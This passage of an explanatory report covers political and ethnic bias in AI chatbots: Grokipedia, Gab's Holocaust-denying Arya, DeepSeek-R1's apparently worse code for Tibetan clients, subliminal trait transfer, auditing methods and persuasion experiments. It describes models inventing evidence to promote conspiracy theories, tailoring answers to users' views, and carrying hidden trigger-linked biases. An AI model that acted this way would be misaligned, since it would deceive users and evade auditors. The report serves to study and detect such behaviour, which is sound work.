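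The test of the owner's politics was much narrower. America PAC, Musk's political spending group, had put at least $100,000 into the races of 27 Republicans in the sample. Their biographies shifted by 0.172, against 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similarly contested races without his money. The gap could be due to chance. With so few politicians, the test could miss a modest extra shift, and it only rules out one larger than about half the shift other Republicans received.

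Koch and Posztos also tested only one way an owner might matter, which is by helping individual candidates. Musk's views could instead have entered the encyclopedia through general instructions about which media to distrust, or through a looser attitude to sources. They would then have affected the biographies of funded and unfunded candidates alike. Koch and Posztos could not tell whether another company's model would write in the same way. If one did, the stretching would be a general tendency of language models, and much less of it would be due to xAI. Their classifier also can't fully distinguish taking sides from describing a politician's positions at length.

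By February 2026, Grok was both suggesting and approving most changes to Grokipedia, according to CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026). In August, DiResta and Robertson's *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (2026) reported that no article they checked had changed since 24 April. More than 13,000 suggested corrections were waiting for an answer, so someone with an unfair biography had nobody to complain to. The public log also now listed some accepted edits as rejected. Reviewing has since resumed, starting with pages such as Barack Obama's and Musk's own, according to Monakhova's Russian-language report, *Grok has started checking articles again*.

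Grokipedia had about 6.7 million visits in June 2026, but it may have more influence through other companies' products. An analysis published in March counted roughly 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in AI systems' answers, most often those of ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, compared with about 25 million citations of Wikipedia. ChatGPT users can therefore receive an answer based on xAI's choices without ever opening one of Musk's products.

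### Chatbots that are open about it

In early 2024, Gab, an American social network popular with the far right, released dozens of chatbots, including an Adolf Hitler character and a general assistant called Arya. Wired reported in February that Gab had instructed Arya to believe that the Holocaust was exaggerated and that the 2020 US election was rigged. Holocaust denial demonises Jews because it accuses them of inventing the murder of their own people. Gab explicitly wrote this denial into Arya's system prompt, so the chatbot's answers can be explained without an accident involving old code or a hostile thread.

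The evidence of intent is in Arya's instructions, whereas for Grok it has to be pieced together from unexplained edits, its owner's complaints and the company's apologies. Musk advertises Grok as "maximally truth-seeking" and politically neutral, so someone who asks it about South Africa may take the reply for a neutral summary. People who go to Gab for a chatbot mostly know what kind of site they are on. Despite the publicity, Arya was still running in November 2025, when The New York Times reported that its instructions described it as a right-wing, nationalist and Christian model.

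## Can a bias be hidden in a model, and can auditors find it?

Anyone who saw Arya's system prompt could tell what Gab wanted from it. A bias from a model's training leaves no such text, and it may appear only when somebody mentions a particular group. In November 2025 the US security company CrowdStrike reported what looked like such a bias in DeepSeek-R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released for anyone to download. R1 wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned.

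### DeepSeek-R1 and the client in Tibet

CrowdStrike researchers compiled 50 coding tasks, in areas such as web development and cryptography, for *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). The system prompt called the model a helpful assistant that generates code, and the researchers added various details about the client, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They tried 121 versions of the prompt on every task and ran each combination five times, because a model's answers vary from run to run, for a total of 30,250 tests. The client's location and beliefs were irrelevant to the tasks, so they should not have affected the code.

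R1's programs had severe security flaws 19% of the time when the prompt had no added words, and 27.2% of the time when the prompt described the client as an industrial control system in Tibet. That is 8.2 percentage points higher, a relative increase of 43%, which CrowdStrike describes as "almost 50%". Nearly three-quarters of the programs for the Tibetan client had no severe flaw.

Each percentage is based on only 250 programs, far fewer than the total number of tests. The 27.2% rate means 68 flawed programs, compared with about 48 at a rate of 19%. The plain prompt also mentions neither Tibet nor industrial control, so the comparison changes two things at once. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, an account of CrowdStrike's first results from September 2025, gives a rate of 22.8% for industrial control systems in general. If that figure and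 the 27.2% come from the same tests, adding Tibet raised the number of flawed programs from 57 to 68 in 250. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that big about one time in four.

The evidence for a real effect goes beyond that one comparison. CrowdStrike found statistically significant differences for several of the added phrases, and the ones it names are politically sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party. With 121 versions, a few would look bad by chance, but it is unlikely that those few would happen to involve Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet. The September account also gives a much larger rise, to 42.1%, for a client belonging to the militant group Islamic State. But CrowdStrike has published few of the individual results, and Lawfare, a US publication on law and security, said readers could only guess at some of the comparisons.

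R1's refusals are clearer evidence of a political bias. It declined to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, while Western models almost always wrote it. R1 displays its reasoning before it answers, and in some of these cases the reasoning included a remark that helping the group "might be against policies", followed by a detailed plan for the program. R1 then replied only that it couldn't assist. CrowdStrike tested the downloaded model, without the filters that DeepSeek may put on its app, so the refusals must come from the model's training.

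*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, by the researcher gersonkroiz, reports a failure to reproduce the finding about insecure code. gersonkroiz ran two of CrowdStrike's triggers and a neutral control on 20 tasks, five times each. The triggers made no noticeable difference, whether an AI judge scored the code from 1 to 5 or answered a yes-or-no question about one specific flaw. They also made no difference in another 282 samples, which an ordinary program checked for the flaws. R1 worked normally even for a company that promoted Falun Gong's ideology, and began to refuse only when the prompt linked the company to a "Falun Gong terrorist group".

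This is weaker evidence against CrowdStrike than it may seem. Reliably detecting a rise from 19% to 27% takes about 400 programs per version, and the first of these tests had 100. Its judge also rated 85% of R1's programs as insecure without any trigger, which left little room for that rate to rise. The researchers acknowledge that they had no background in security, and CrowdStrike had left out many details they needed. Nobody seems to have published a retest on DeepSeek's later models. The effect on code is therefore unconfirmed. The refusals did happen, though how often evidently depends on the wording.

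### Sabotage or side effect

CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests instead that DeepSeek trained the model to follow the party's line, as Chinese rules on AI content encourage, and that R1 came to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with bad things. Those words would then trigger bad behaviour, including bad code when the task is coding.

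The idea comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which narrow training spreads into wider bad behaviour. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to write insecure code. After this training, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, up from 0% before, according to Nature Asia's Japanese-language summary. One such answer was that AI should enslave humanity.

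Nobody yet knows how the behaviour spreads from one task to another. *Emergent Misalignment*, an earlier paper by the same group, found that the effect disappeared if the training examples gave a harmless reason for the insecure code, such as a lesson on security. The effect therefore depended on what sort of conduct the examples appeared to represent, as well as on the code itself. Others who repeated the experiment argue, in *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*, that the training removed the model's restraint without giving it bad aims.

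Either way, CrowdStrike's explanation has a gap. In the experiments, training on bad code led to bad answers about other things. Nobody has demonstrated that political training can lead a model to write bad code only for certain clients, as it would have to in R1. Researchers could test it by training two copies of an open model, one with the political material and one without, and comparing the code they write for the same Tibetan client.

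Tom's Hardware lists other possible explanations, taken from the Washington Post article that broke the story. One is deliberate sabotage, since flawed code is less obvious than a refusal. Another is that DeepSeek worked harder on a market it wanted, since R1 wrote its most secure code for American clients. The model may also have learned from far more programming material from the United States than from Tibet. DeepSeek had not responded to the Post's questions. The Islamic State result fits a learned association at least as well as an order from Beijing, because writers almost everywhere describe that group as evil.

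Another possibility is that small changes of wording often alter the code, whatever the words refer to. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that tiny random changes to a prompt can make a model's code less secure. *The Language of Security* (2026) reports that removing a single grammatical element from a prompt sometimes significantly changed the likelihood of insecure code. The clients in CrowdStrike's prompts were in the USA, Hong Kong, Taiwan or Tibet, and none was in a small, remote and politically harmless place such as Bhutan. If R1 wrote equally poor code for a client there, Chinese politics would be an unlikely reason.

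### Traits that pass through unrelated text

CrowdStrike found much the same biases, often in a more extreme form, in a smaller model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. Developers increasingly train models on text written by other models. If that text contains political opinions, the new model can pick them up. But a trait can also pass between models through unrelated text, as Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* with a preference for owls.

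Researchers told one model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They threw out any answer that contained anything other than numbers and fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the rest. The student had started as a copy of the teacher and never saw the instruction about owls. Yet after fine-tuning, it named the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before.

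Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) repeated this with ordinary sentences in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*. A teacher model that favoured dolphins reworded 1,000 statements on subjects such as software updates, and filters removed any version that changed the meaning or hinted at the animal. A student model trained on the rest chose dolphins 19 points more often than a student whose teacher had no favourite. When the teacher favoured eagles, the rise was 11 points. It was only 2 or 3 points for wolves and elephants, and too small to distinguish from chance for owls. The teacher that favoured dolphins also reworded insults to dolphins, such as calling them vicious bullies. It kept the meaning of the insults, yet its student still chose dolphins 18 points more often. Insults reworded by a neutral teacher had no significant effect, so repetition of the word "dolphin" doesn't explain the result.

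Researchers dispute the mechanism. One theory is that a model's words are linked, so that making "owl" more likely also makes certain unrelated numbers slightly more likely. Training a student on those numbers would then make "owl" more likely. Different models would have different links, which could explain why the effect is strongest when teacher and student start out identical. But Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, also found a weak effect between different models, and found that the result depends heavily on how developers train the student. The same lists of numbers from a teacher that favoured cats produced one student that named cats 3% of the time and another that named them 87% of the time.

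The original experiments used simple traits, and the researchers said more complex traits needed further study, according to Nature Asia. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) has since shown that social stereotypes can also pass between models in this way.

An auditor therefore can't clear a model just by reading its training data. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking which model wrote the data and testing that model for unwanted traits. The choice of questions also matters. When Feng and colleagues asked their students for a favourite animal in one word, many replied "Qwen", the name of an AI model. The same students kept mentioning their teacher's animal in stories and other everyday answers, so asking only the direct question would have missed the trait.

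### How a paired test works

CrowdStrike's study used a version of the most common method for auditing a model from the outside. The auditor writes prompts that are identical except for the group or party they name, and looks for a consistent difference between the answers.

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot makes landlords suspicious of Muslims. She writes 20 questions such as "A Catholic family wants to rent my flat. What should I check first?", then writes a second version of each about a Muslim family and a third about a Lutheran family. The Lutheran version lets her measure how much the answers change when the religion changes but she has no reason to expect bias. She asks the chatbot every version ten times. Readers who cannot see the family's religion then mark each answer that recommends a criminal records check.

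| Family in the question | Answers | Recommending a records check | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholic | 200 | 24 | 12% |
| Lutheran | 200 | 26 | 13% |
| Muslim | 200 | 44 | 22% |

The gap between Catholics and Muslims is 10 percentage points. To test whether chance could explain it, the auditor takes the 20 answers to the first question, ten from each version, shuffles them and deals them into two new piles of ten. She does the same for the other questions, then calculates the gap between the piles. A computer can repeat this thousands of times. A gap of 10 points or more, in either direction, would appear in about one round in a hundred, so chance is a poor explanation. The Lutheran answers make it less likely that any change of name would have had the same effect.

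Auditors need to collect many answers per version. If the auditor had collected only 20, she might have found two recommendations for Catholics (10%) and four for Muslims (20%). Those shares would look almost as bad as before, but shuffling would produce a gap that large about two times in three.

The method works best when the name should make no difference, as when it belongs to a tenant or to the client for a piece of software. It is harder to use on political parties because their records differ. An accurate chatbot should describe them differently, so the auditor must first decide which differences the facts justify.

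### Watching one chatbot over time

Shuffling can also show that a chatbot has changed. For *Don't Change My View*, Paul Kröger and Emilio Barkett of Columbia University adapted a test that other researchers had devised to detect the unauthorised use of a system prompt. An auditor asks a chatbot a fixed set of general questions several times and saves the answers, then repeats the process later. A program converts every answer into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. If μ₁ is the average of the earlier lists and μ₂ the average of the later ones, their similarity is

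s = (μ₁ · μ₂) ÷ (|μ₁| × |μ₂|).

The similarity, s, equals 1 when the two averages point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The auditor then repeatedly shuffles the old and new answers to each question and recalculates s each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a similarity as low as the real one, the auditor reports a change.

Kröger and Barkett tried this on their own changes. When they gave GPT-4o a religious outlook through its system prompt, the test detected 73 of 77 changes and raised one false alarm in 23 cases where they had changed nothing. They also wrote prompts that made the model believe a conspiracy theory but told it to keep quiet about it. The test detected all 62 of these changes, even though none of its questions were about the theory. With Grok 4's long published prompt, it detected 37 out of 37, though these were all repeats of a single edit.

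The auditor needs only the chatbot's answers, so an outsider could have run such a test on Grok throughout 2025, while xAI was rewriting its instructions. The test would have been good at detecting that the answers had changed, but it would not have shown in which direction. Even a typing error in the prompt can set it off. An auditor who ran it every day with a 5% threshold would expect about 18 false alarms in a year in which nothing changed. Kröger and Barkett tested only edits to system prompts, and they expect fine-tuning and changes to sources to be harder to isolate.

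### When the answer depends on who is asking

A chatbot can give its worst answers only to certain users, and an auditor who reveals nothing about herself will never see them. The political scientist Joan Timoneda tested six systems for *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, using 7,500 scripted conversations in which the user's politics varied at random. The invented user chatted for a while and mentioned a view on a topic such as abortion, then asked whether it should be legal and pressed twice for a direct answer. AI judges scored each answer from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases) and counted refusals separately.

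When asked about abortion, OpenAI's GPT answered almost everybody and adjusted its answers to the user, averaging 8.4 for strongly liberal users and 4.8 for strongly conservative ones. Google's Gemma refused every time. Anthropic's Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and in about 3% of its answers to everyone else. Grok refused most users, and the answers it did give were at or below the middle of the scale for liberals and close to 0 for strong conservatives. All six systems agreed with users about pineapple on pizza, which shows that they could adapt to the user. When they held back on abortion, it was therefore because of how their developers had built them, whether or not anyone had planned each difference.

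On climate change, Grok scored 9.6 out of 10 for agreement with the scientific consensus when the user revealed nothing about themselves. It averaged 6.8 with a strong sceptic, and it took the sceptics' side outright in roughly a quarter of its answers to them. An audit without invented users would have given Grok a nearly perfect score. Every system condemned Nazism, however, even when the user sympathised with it.

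Timoneda had also put the abortion script to Grok 3 in February 2026, so that release can be compared with Grok 4.3 in July. Grok 3 adapted its answers to the user's views on both sides. When it took a position, it averaged 9.2 for strongly liberal users and 1.9 for moderately conservative ones. Grok 4.3 still moved towards conservatives' views but no longer towards liberals'. Its answers to liberals averaged between 3.9 and 4.7, depending on how often they had pressed it. It also answered conservatives more often. Its answers to moderate conservatives averaged 3.6, which was less restrictive than Grok 3's, so the move to the right came from its treatment of liberals.

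An ordinary bias score would have missed this. If refusals count as a neutral 5, the averages for the two releases are 5.1 and 4.7. But the comparison has weaknesses. Grok 3 took a position with strong conservatives only twice, and when a model answers some users and refuses others, the averages for two releases can come from very different conversations. The February conversations were also not part of Timoneda's preregistered plan, and a single AI judge scored them. They can't be repeated because xAI no longer lets anyone query Grok 3, so the comparison is possible only because Timoneda kept the old answers.

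### Who judges the judges?

The main audit produced 22,500 answers, too many for a person to read. Timoneda used two AI judges from different companies, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and excluded answers on which they disagreed. They agreed on the type of answer in 94% of cases. A person coded a sample of 700, and 78% of those scores were within one point of the AI judges' scores. Both judges were also among the six systems being audited, so Timoneda recalculated everything with each judge alone, and the main results stayed the same.

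CrowdStrike had a person check its AI judge on 85 randomly chosen programs, and the judge was right about 91% of them. That 9% error rate is slightly larger than the effect the judge was used to measure. Errors spread evenly across all clients would make the comparison less precise without creating a false gap, but a false gap could appear if the judge rated code more harshly when it mentioned Uyghurs or Tibet. The check could not rule this out because it averaged less than one program for each of the 121 versions of the prompt.

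AI judges can be easy to sway. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) tested how models' search for security flaws changed with the way the code was introduced. Meta's LLaMA 4 flagged 91% of flawed C and C++ programs after a neutral introduction, but 54% after one that framed the code positively. It flagged sound programs about as often (91% and 57%). The positive introduction therefore made the model less likely to flag programs in general, but even after the neutral one it could hardly tell flawed programs from sound ones.

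Human readers are not a neutral standard either, because they disagree about what a biased answer looks like. Hiding the group's name from the judge, as in the landlord test, removes one source of prejudice, but this is impossible when the answer is about the group itself. For code, a better option is to use an ordinary program to check for known flaws, as in one of the failed replication's tests.

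### What auditors need to see

An auditor can run paired tests just by asking a model many questions, but has to know which copy of the model is answering. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared answers from DeepSeek-R1 and several other models to 100 questions on topics sensitive in China. R1's answers differed consistently from the others', but those from a copy of R1 hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not, so someone who tested only that copy would have found nothing unusual. The result also depends on which models R1 is compared with. Most of the others were Western, and R1 might look ordinary beside other Chinese models.

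Auditors can do much more with a model that anyone can download. They can remove the filters around it, as CrowdStrike did, and repeat the test years later on the same version. With a closed model such as Grok, they depend on the owner to keep old releases available and to publish the current system prompt and a record of its changes. Cloud and colleagues want developers to examine the internals of their models as well, because a trait can enter through data that appear harmless.

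None of this normally shows whether anyone intended the bias. An order to sabotage Tibetan clients, a side effect of political training and a shortage of Tibetan training material could each have produced the same 68 flawed programs. More tests could rule out some explanations. For example, testing with a client in Bhutan would help to rule out the shortage of material. But more tests couldn't distinguish a developer who planned the flaws from one who discovered them and didn't fix them, just as no test could distinguish the two benefits offices with identical postcode scores.

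R1's remark that helping Falun Gong "might be against policies" is the closest thing to a stated motive in any of the outputs from these studies. It makes a deliberate rule about such groups more likely. But a model's displayed reasoning is also generated text, and it may be no more reliable than Grok's guess about who had edited its prompt. DeepSeek has not published the documents it used to train R1, which would show whether there was such a rule.

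## Do people take on a chatbot's bias?

An audit can show that a chatbot's answers lean towards a party or against a minority, but not whether those answers change readers' minds. Testing that requires experiments on people, and researchers have run some very large ones since 2024.

### How a persuasion experiment works

Researchers usually recruit people online, pay them a small fee and ask them to rate an opinion from 0 to 100. A computer randomly assigns each person to a chatbot, they talk for a few minutes, and the person rates the opinion again. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics and everything else, including traits nobody measured. If the groups differ afterwards by more than chance would produce, the chatbots caused the difference.

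The effect is the average change in one group minus the average change in the comparison group. Suppose 500 people talk to a chatbot that favours a road toll, and their average support for the toll rises from 50 to 58. Another 500 talk to a chatbot about pets, and their support rises from 50 to 51, perhaps because answering the question twice made them think. The effect is 8 − 1 = 7 points. If the second group had instead talked to a chatbot that opposed the toll, and their support had dropped from 50 to 44, the effect would be 8 − (−6) = 14 points. The first group's support rose by 8 points in both cases, so two effects are comparable only if their comparison groups are.

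An average also doesn't show how many people moved. An average of seven points could mean that everybody moved by seven, or that one person in seven went from 50 to 100 and nobody else moved. To compare studies that use different scales, researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary, and call the result *d*. If the standard deviation is 25, an effect of 7 points gives a *d* of 0.28, which most psychologists would call small.

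### Chatbots with a hidden lean

The experiment that most resembles an owner secretly biasing a chatbot is also one of the smallest. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) assigned 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. The researchers created the bias by adding hidden text to each message, much like a system prompt, and did not tell participants about it until the end.

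In one task, people used the chatbot to learn about obscure policies and then gave their opinion. On policies that liberals usually support, the conservative chatbot moved people in both parties to the right. The odds of a larger shift to the right were about four times as high as with the neutral chatbot. On policies that conservatives usually support, the liberal chatbot moved people in both parties to the left. A chatbot can change opinions even if nobody has deliberately tilted it. The neutral chatbot had already moved people to the left on the policies that liberals usually support, so the liberal chatbot had no extra effect on those.

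In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing up a budget. Democrats who consulted the conservative chatbot cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points on average and gave veterans' services 5.5 more. Republicans who consulted the liberal one took 6.6 points from public safety and gave education 5.0 more. People who noticed that their chatbot was biased moved about as much as those who didn't. People who said they knew more about AI moved slightly less, but the researchers could not assign knowledge at random.

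About four in five participants began the first task by asking what the policy was, as they might with a search engine. This makes the study closer to everyday use than most later ones. But one of the topics was the Lacey Act of 1900, a wildlife law that few people have firm views on, so the results are weaker evidence about long-held opinions.

### Persuading voters

Two much larger projects appeared in Nature and Science in December 2025. In the first, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) assigned people to chatbots that argued for one of two candidates in an upcoming national election. Participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

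Among 2,306 Americans, those who talked to a chatbot arguing for Donald Trump ended up 2.9 points closer to him on a 0-to-100 scale than those who talked to one arguing for Kamala Harris. The gap between opposing chatbots was 10.0 points among 1,530 Canadians and 9.9 among 2,118 Poles. As in the second version of the road toll example, these gaps combine the effects of both chatbots, so if both sides were equally persuasive, each moved Canadians by about five points.

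The chatbots lost much of their influence when the researchers told them to avoid facts and evidence. The gap shrank to about 4.2 points in Canada and 2.2 in Poland. In Canada, the chatbot arguing for the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, raised the share of people intending to vote for him by 7.2 percentage points when it could use facts and by 2.5 when it couldn't.

The same team found a far larger effect on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise some psychedelic drugs. Among 193 people without strong views on the measure, support was 22.7 points higher after a chatbot argued for it than after one argued against it. This is probably because most Americans had heard about Trump for years but had hardly thought about psychedelics. A chatbot's owner would therefore find it easier to influence opinions on an unfamiliar law or minority than on a famous politician.

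Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, estimate that political advertising realistically changes vote choice by less than one percentage point. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that the Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points, roughly four times the effect of advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

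In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults across 707 political issues. They compared people whom a chatbot had tried to persuade with a control group that had no such conversation.

Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, while models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Some techniques psychologists recommend, such as appealing to the person's moral values, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Giving the model information about the person added less than half a point on average. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

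The two teams disagree about whether conversation persuades people more than a static message. Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for interactive messages, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found GPT-4o 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word text. That difference is only about three points, which is easy to miss in a small experiment, so Hackenburg's very large British sample is the better guide.

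A model's size affected how persuasive it was less than training aimed at persuasion did. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that using ten times as much computing power in a model's original training adds 1.6 points. Persuasion training raised a small model that anyone can download from about 6 points to about 9, level with a version of GPT-4o. Persuasive AI is therefore not limited to the owners of the largest systems.

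The more persuasive chatbots were also less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of everything they tested would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 if they had disagreed at the start, with almost 30% of its claims inaccurate. The false claims do not seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, its accuracy fell slightly and it became no more persuasive. Persuasion seems to depend on the number of claims that sound relevant, and a chatbot that tries to produce a great many of them will get more of them wrong.

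### Arguing for a conspiracy theory

If people respond to the number of claims and cannot check them during the conversation, a chatbot should be able to spread a false belief as easily as it corrects one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and only those who rated its truth between 25 and 75 out of 100 could continue. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false. The researchers randomly assigned a chatbot to argue for or against the theory, and in three of the experiments they allowed it to invent evidence.

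In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards removed raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In the second, the ordinary GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9. OpenAI's safeguards made no detectable difference, and the model tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was supposed to. One person thought it about as likely as not that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. After the chatbot backed the idea with invented evidence, the person's rating rose from 49 to 99.

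Few people in the first experiment moved by 40 points or more. The share was 7% among those who heard arguments for their theory and 16% among those who heard arguments against it. The false arguments mostly persuaded people that the theory might have some truth to it, while the true ones led a smaller number to abandon it. Participants rated the two chatbots as about equally unbiased.

Everyone who had talked to a promoting chatbot then read a warning that the AI might have used false information, and a second chatbot rebutted the first one's false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. The person whose belief had reached 99 ended at 10.

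This is encouraging, but the correction had advantages that are rare outside a laboratory. It came within minutes, the people responsible for the deception admitted it, and the second chatbot had a transcript of everything the first had told the participant. Someone misled by an ordinary chatbot would have to suspect they had been misled and look for a correction themselves. Because the researchers rightly corrected everybody, we also can't tell from the experiments how long the false belief would have lasted.

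### Telling the model to be truthful

In the third experiment, with 818 people, Costello and colleagues told the ordinary GPT-4o that it must "always use accurate and truthful arguments". Arguing for the theory now raised belief by only 4.6 points, while arguing against it still lowered belief by 11.0. Of the claims made in support of the theory, 5.9% were false, down from 22.8% in the second experiment.

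In 15% of conversations, the model failed to argue for the theory as instructed, often because it began presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations, which explains part of the improvement. When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% as large as in the second experiment. It could still mislead by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context. For example, a chatbot could truthfully say that governments have seeded clouds to make rain, but omit that the trails behind airliners are mostly ice crystals. A rule against false claims would not prohibit this, nor would it have prohibited Grok's instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump.

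The comparison with the second experiment is not randomised, because the researchers recruited the two groups separately, and their average ages were 59 and 48. The comparison within the third experiment is more reliable, because the researchers randomly assigned people to hear one side or the other. In that experiment, the arguments against shifted people's views more than twice as much as the arguments for.

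The total gap between the two sides, about 26 points in the first experiment, is well established, but the share due to each side is less certain because none of the four experiments included a group that talked about something neutral. The researchers instead rely on earlier work in which people who chatted about an unrelated subject hardly changed their beliefs.

Another project did include a control group. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) recruited people with conspiratorial views about the attempt to kill Trump in July 2024 or the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, within days of each event. A chatbot that argued against those views lowered belief by about 7 points more than a chat on an unrelated topic did. When the researchers asked about a new attack one to two months later,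 people who had discussed the Trump attempt with that chatbot were less inclined to suspect a cover-up, but those who had discussed Kirk's murder were not. The project confirms that a chatbot can weaken conspiracy beliefs, but no comparable test exists of whether one can strengthen them.

### Four newer models

In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues gave each of 1,272 people one of four models that were among the most advanced at the time. These are the results when the models were told to argue for the theory and were allowed to invent evidence.

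| Model | Conversations in which it argued for the theory | Change in belief | Supporting claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 | 41% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 | 4% |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory it was supposed to promote, so a company can build a capable model that resists such an order, though the other three companies evidently had not. Claude made a share of false claims about half as large as Grok's and persuaded people at least as much, which again suggests that a persuasive case doesn't depend on lies. Resistance like GPT-5.2's protects the public from customers who misuse a model, but much less from the owner, who can retrain it, as the researchers' partners had done to remove GPT-4o's safeguards.

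People were more careful about what they would say in public. Before and after the conversation, they wrote a social media post about their theory and rated how likely they were to share it. The share who would post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points after they heard arguments against it. After they heard arguments for it, the share rose by no more than 9 points with any model, and none of the rises was clearly more than chance. The posts were imaginary, so the results only measure intentions, but they suggest that a chatbot could persuade many people privately with little sign of it on social media.

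### Support for refugees

Hostility to a group involves feelings as well as beliefs. In *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees*, Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues (2026) used chatbots to try to improve people's feelings about refugees, in three experiments with 1,358 people. One chatbot corrected mistaken beliefs about refugees, another interviewed people about their values, and a third encouraged empathy. A fourth led people through a role-play in which they had to leave home, reach a border and describe their thoughts and feelings. The comparison group chatted about cats and dogs.

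In the first experiment, with 554 people in Britain, the role-play raised support for refugees by 9.7 points more than the chat about pets did, and support for policies that help refugees by 5.7 points. The effect size for the first figure (*d* = 0.45) was somewhat above the average of 0.36 for efforts to reduce prejudice. The chatbot that corrected mistaken beliefs had no clear effect. This contrasts with the election studies, where facts accounted for most of the persuasion, and suggests that what persuades people about a candidate may not persuade them about a group.

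None of the chatbots clearly changed participants' general perceptions of refugees, such as how warm or trustworthy they seemed, though participants did become more willing to help refugees. In a second experiment, with 250 people in Kenya, the role-play raised support by 12.6 points but again barely changed perceptions.

In the third experiment, another 554 people in Britain gave their opinions only after the conversation, so that nobody could repeat an earlier answer. The role-play raised support by 7.7 points straight afterwards. Two weeks later the estimates were 5.9 points for support and 9.6 for policies, but neither was statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons, so the effect may or may not have lasted. The researchers estimated that a proper test would need about 200 people in each group, roughly twice as many as they had.

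After twelve rounds of imagining life as a refugee, a participant can also easily guess which answer the researchers hope for, and may give it out of politeness.

### Talking to the other party

*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,960 Americans, using chatbots that answered as a typical member of the opposing party. In one study, Democrats who had questioned a "Republican" chatbot about environmental policy for ten minutes rated Republicans at 29 out of 100 for warmth, compared with 17 among those who had chatted about pets or played the video game Space Invaders.

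In another study, people had to choose between talking to a real member of the other party and spending three minutes thinking about their own death. The conversation was chosen by 67% of those who had first chatted with the other party's chatbot, compared with 61% of those who had chatted about pets. They then had to do what they had chosen, which makes this better evidence than a rating with no consequences.

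The chatbots seem to have worked by correcting people's idea of the other side, even though they exaggerated each party's views. On a five-point scale of concern for the environment, real Republicans averaged 3.7 and their chatbot scored 3.1, while real Democrats averaged 4.1 and theirs scored 4.6. Democrats had imagined Republicans as even more hostile to green products than the chatbot was, so it still brought them closer to the truth. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that portrayed a group as worse than people already believed would probably make them colder towards that group, but the researchers did not test one.

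### Could a chatbot increase hatred of a minority?

None of these experiments measured whether a chatbot can make people more hostile to an ethnic or religious group. Testing this would raise an ethical problem, because it might leave participants with a new hatred. Researchers can rebut a false claim about the moon landing, but they can't be sure that a rebuttal would also remove a newly formed dislike of a group.

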